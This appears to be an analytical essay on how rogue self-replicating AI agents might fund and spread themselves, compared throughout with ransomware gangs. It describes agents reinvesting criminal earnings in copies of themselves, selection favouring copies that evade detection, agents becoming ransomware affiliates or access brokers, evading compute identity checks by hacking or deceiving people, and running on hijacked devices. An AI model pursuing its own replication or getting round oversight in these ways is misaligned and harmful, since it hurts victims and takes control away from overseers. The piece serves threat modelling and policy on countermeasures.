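Conti's core team probably spent less than a tenth of its share of the ransoms on growth. An AI agent has no family or retirement to save for, so it could reinvest nearly everything if it controls its own wallet and its goal is to keep running.

Gangs also have to turn their cryptocurrency into ordinary money to pay wages and buy apartments, which gives exchanges and police a chance to stop them. Some AI services and cloud companies accept cryptocurrency, according to Qu and colleagues, so an agent might never need to exchange its coins. It would still lose money to thieves and to its own mistakes, as several agents with wallets already have.

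Many agents would have owners, however. If an owner took half of the $10 daily surplus in the growth example, the population would grow by 1% a day instead of 2%. The owner might spend that money on something harmless, or on more dangerous crimes, in which case the result would look much like an ordinary criminal business with cheap labour.

Agents' biggest advantage is in acquiring skills. Conti had to recruit and pay each new hacker, but once one agent has learned to do a job well, its instructions and tools are easy to share with every copy. Conti was short of competent managers, while a population of agents would need to develop only one. But copies also share weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may stop all, much as one recovery tool worked for many GandCrab victims.

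Agents could pay people to do tasks the agents can't do themselves. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a site where agents already hire humans for physical tasks, and warn that agents could use similar sites to hire people for crimes. Like some of Conti's programmers, the workers might not know they were helping with a crime.

Access to a company's network would also be cheap, at an average price of $439 in early 2026. One agent in the growth example would have to save for 44 days to buy it, while 1,000 agents pooling their money could afford it in just over an hour. The agents could therefore probably buy what gangs buy. But ransomware gangs with very little money also reached large victims, so a population that reinvests ten times as much of its income would not necessarily escalate ten times as fast.

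### Whether larger victims would be worth the risk

An agent that only needs to cover its costs has no obvious reason to attack a hospital. Its goal might be to publish poetry or to stay online, and police attention would interfere with either. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* quotes computer scientist Vishal Misra, who says the agents in the Hugging Face attack did what they were trained to do. If he is right, agents trained and instructed to do harmless work might keep doing it.

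Selection could change the population even if no agent changes its goal. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that copies which earn more, avoid detection and resist interference will replace those that don't. By the same argument, selection would also favor agents that stay quiet, because cutting off a country's fuel supply attracts attention.

It is unclear which effect would be stronger. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* models competition between cooperative and uncooperative AI systems. It cites the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that uncooperative systems will probably spread better, but its own central estimate gives neither kind an advantage, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

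The growth example can show how toleration affects this choice. Suppose the authorities shut down 1% of quiet agents each day and 5% of those that extort companies. If quiet agents each earn $60 a day, their population grows by 1% a day. Extorting agents must each earn $80 a day for theirs to grow as fast. An extorting agent lasts 20 days on average, so it must bring in $400 more over its lifetime than a quiet agent earns in the same time.

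REvil's average ransom in Germany was about €80,000. Even if only one in 200 extorting agents collected a ransom of $80,000 and shared it with the others, extortion would pay as well as quiet work. A policy of leaving quiet agents alone and pursuing harmful ones would therefore discourage extortion only if the authorities acted very quickly or agents almost never got paid.

Rogue AIs might have trouble getting paid. Companies have become less willing to pay even well-known gangs. A rogue agent would have no reputation and be hard to punish for breaking a promise. A victim paying for silence would also have to believe that every copy of the agent would stay silent.

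An agent could still do damage while making almost no money, as WannaCry did. Some agents might have destructive instructions, and others might accidentally break something important while stealing computing power. Such accidents would be more likely with more agents.

### Joining the existing criminal market

Agents could avoid the reputation problem by becoming affiliates of a ransomware service, which would give them working encryption, a negotiation site and a name that victims recognise. The Gentlemen offers affiliates a 90% share, so an $80,000 ransom would bring an agent $72,000, enough for 144 copies in the growth example. The agent would not have to save for years or invent a new kind of extortion.

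The operator would get partners that work all day and can attack many companies at once. But operators have good reason to be careful, because an agent may be worse at keeping secrets than a human criminal. Skynet gave all its instructions to Symantec's trap. An agent that gave away an operator's login details could expose the whole service.

Agents and operators could also cheat each other. ALPHV apparently cheated a human affiliate, and an operator might be even more willing to cheat an AI agent, unless the agent could complain on a criminal forum and be believed. Human affiliates might also object to competing with agents that can afford to work for less.

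Selling to gangs requires less trust. An agent could break into networks and offer the access to brokers, who can test a login themselves. It could also buy stolen logins or hire an affiliate as a specialist. The brokers' market is small, which would limit how many agents could support themselves this way, but a few hundred could still supply many gangs.

Collecting access for ransomware gangs is probably the easiest way for a minor rogue AI population to cause major harm. Agents that seem to only send spam might be collecting access that a gang can use against a hospital, much as TrickBot supplied access for Ryuk attacks. The agents would not need to become more capable or more ambitious, because the gang already knows how to use the access.

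A partnership with a ransomware gang might give rogue agents some of the protection they lack. No state is known to shelter such agents, but Russian-language gangs already follow rules against attacking Russia. If agents worked for those gangs and followed the same rules, the Russian authorities would have little reason to look for the computers the agents run on.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

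*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how a rogue population might develop. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly powerful AI. In Ånestrand's version, someone releases a model in mid-2026 that anyone can download for free and that can copy itself across rented computers. People then send agents out with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more.

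By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running. Ånestrand divides them by purpose:

| Purpose | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 |
| Miscellaneous goals | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 |

Making money is the main activity of rogue agents, partly because the people who launch them give them starting resources, and partly because agents that concentrate on earning can afford to run more copies of themselves. Most of them send some money back to a human. Governments could eliminate all rogue agents only by shutting down most data centres, so they pursue the most harmful agents and tolerate many of the others. The destructive group never disappears, because other agents keep joining it.

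The population reaches about a million by April 2027, doubling roughly every 45 days after November. In a comment on the scenario, Ånestrand puts the limit at a few million, because too few computers can run models that large.

In the scenario, the worst developments come more from theft and leaks than from reinvestment. The agents spend their earnings mainly on more copies of themselves, which makes the population larger. They become much more dangerous in early 2027 because China steals OpenBrain's newest model, and because other copies leak through computer suppliers who sell access to the model and people who trick it into handing itself over. A terrorist group then uses a few copies to work on a biological weapon, intending to hold millions of people to ransom. This resembles WannaCry, which used a leaked tool, more than it resembles a gang that saves up for a better one.

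By November 2026 there was no public evidence of anything like 100,000 rogue agents. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reports a similar number, 77,508 active agents on 23 October, but iLands is a hosted service that anyone can join. Qu and colleagues put the cost of a cheap agent at $1 an hour. At that rate, the scenario's 70,000 earners would cost about $613 million a year to run, three-quarters of what all ransomware gangs collected in 2025. A population spending that much would probably have attracted attention, though one running on cheaper models or stolen computers might not have.

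People have started to suspect rogue AI of causing ordinary failures. After a series of outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator, the Homeland Security Secretary said a technology industry contact suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem, and no sign of an attack.

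The scenario may simply not have happened yet. Parts of it have, since criminals have launched agents to steal computing power and some freely available models can copy themselves in tests. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet. Even his estimate puts such a swarm in 2027. He was also describing a sudden takeover by very capable agents, not the gradual rise of a tolerated population.

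### Blocking access to computing

The authorities might be able to stop a rogue population by cutting off its access to computers. They have struggled to stop online fraud, so they probably can't prevent agents from earning money illegally. But agents have to spend that money on processors, and the companies that rent out processors can check who their customers are. A larger population would also use more computing and be easier to notice. Ransomware gangs don't have this weakness, because a human criminal needs only a laptop and can wait months between attacks.

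The main reply is that there are too many suppliers of computing power. People all over the world own powerful graphics processors that nobody tracks, and some companies rent out processors while asking customers few questions. Agents could pay humans to rent or buy processors for them. If most countries introduced strict checks, a few might keep theirs loose to attract business.

Suppliers may also prefer not to check who their customers are. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Gulf News that an agent paying for its own service would have nobody to turn it off. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments require strict identity checks in 2027, and suppliers who profit from rogue agents oppose them. Many agents get past the checks by hacking, or by paying or deceiving people. In 2025, Grey and Segerie listed identity checks among the main remaining obstacles to replication,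 but models have improved since then.

Qu and colleagues conclude that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence". Both sides of the argument could accept this. A few agents could probably always find a computer somewhere, but the population's growth depends on the price of computing. In the growth example, paying middlemen an extra 20% for computing would raise agents' running costs from $50 to $60, and they could no longer afford any copies. Identity checks could therefore limit growth even if every agent evaded them, as long as evasion was expensive enough.

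Checks would do less against agents that need little computing power. The largest models need several powerful servers linked together, which only some suppliers can offer, but smaller ones run on a single processor. *The Closing Window* (2026) says it is very likely that even a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a group of computers that nobody monitors. It adds that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

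Blocking payments could also push agents to steal computing power. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experimental worm that ran on hijacked processors, so no supplier could cut it off. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether AI models could run on cheap household devices. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), its researchers ran a fairly capable model on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token email would take 43 minutes.

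A larger model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight devices in a simulated network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made the break-in trivially easy and called the result an upper bound on what would happen in reality. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. If smaller models keep improving at the same rate, Anthropic expects them to complete the sequence by the end of 2026.

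Such a population would pay nothing for computing, so identity checks and frozen wallets would not affect it. It would also be slow, probably too slow to negotiate with many victims. Its early versions would need days to double in number, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication*. The researchers advise people to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for self-copying agents that are "here to stay", as Cybernews puts it in *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

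Internet providers could still act against a rogue AI population. When they quarantined customers infected by Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody told the customers. At a steady rate, that removes about 16% of the remaining infections each day with quarantine and 9% without. A population that doubles every five days grows by about 15% a day, so only quarantine would outpace it, and only narrowly. An agent that changes its methods would probably also be harder to detect than Mirai was.
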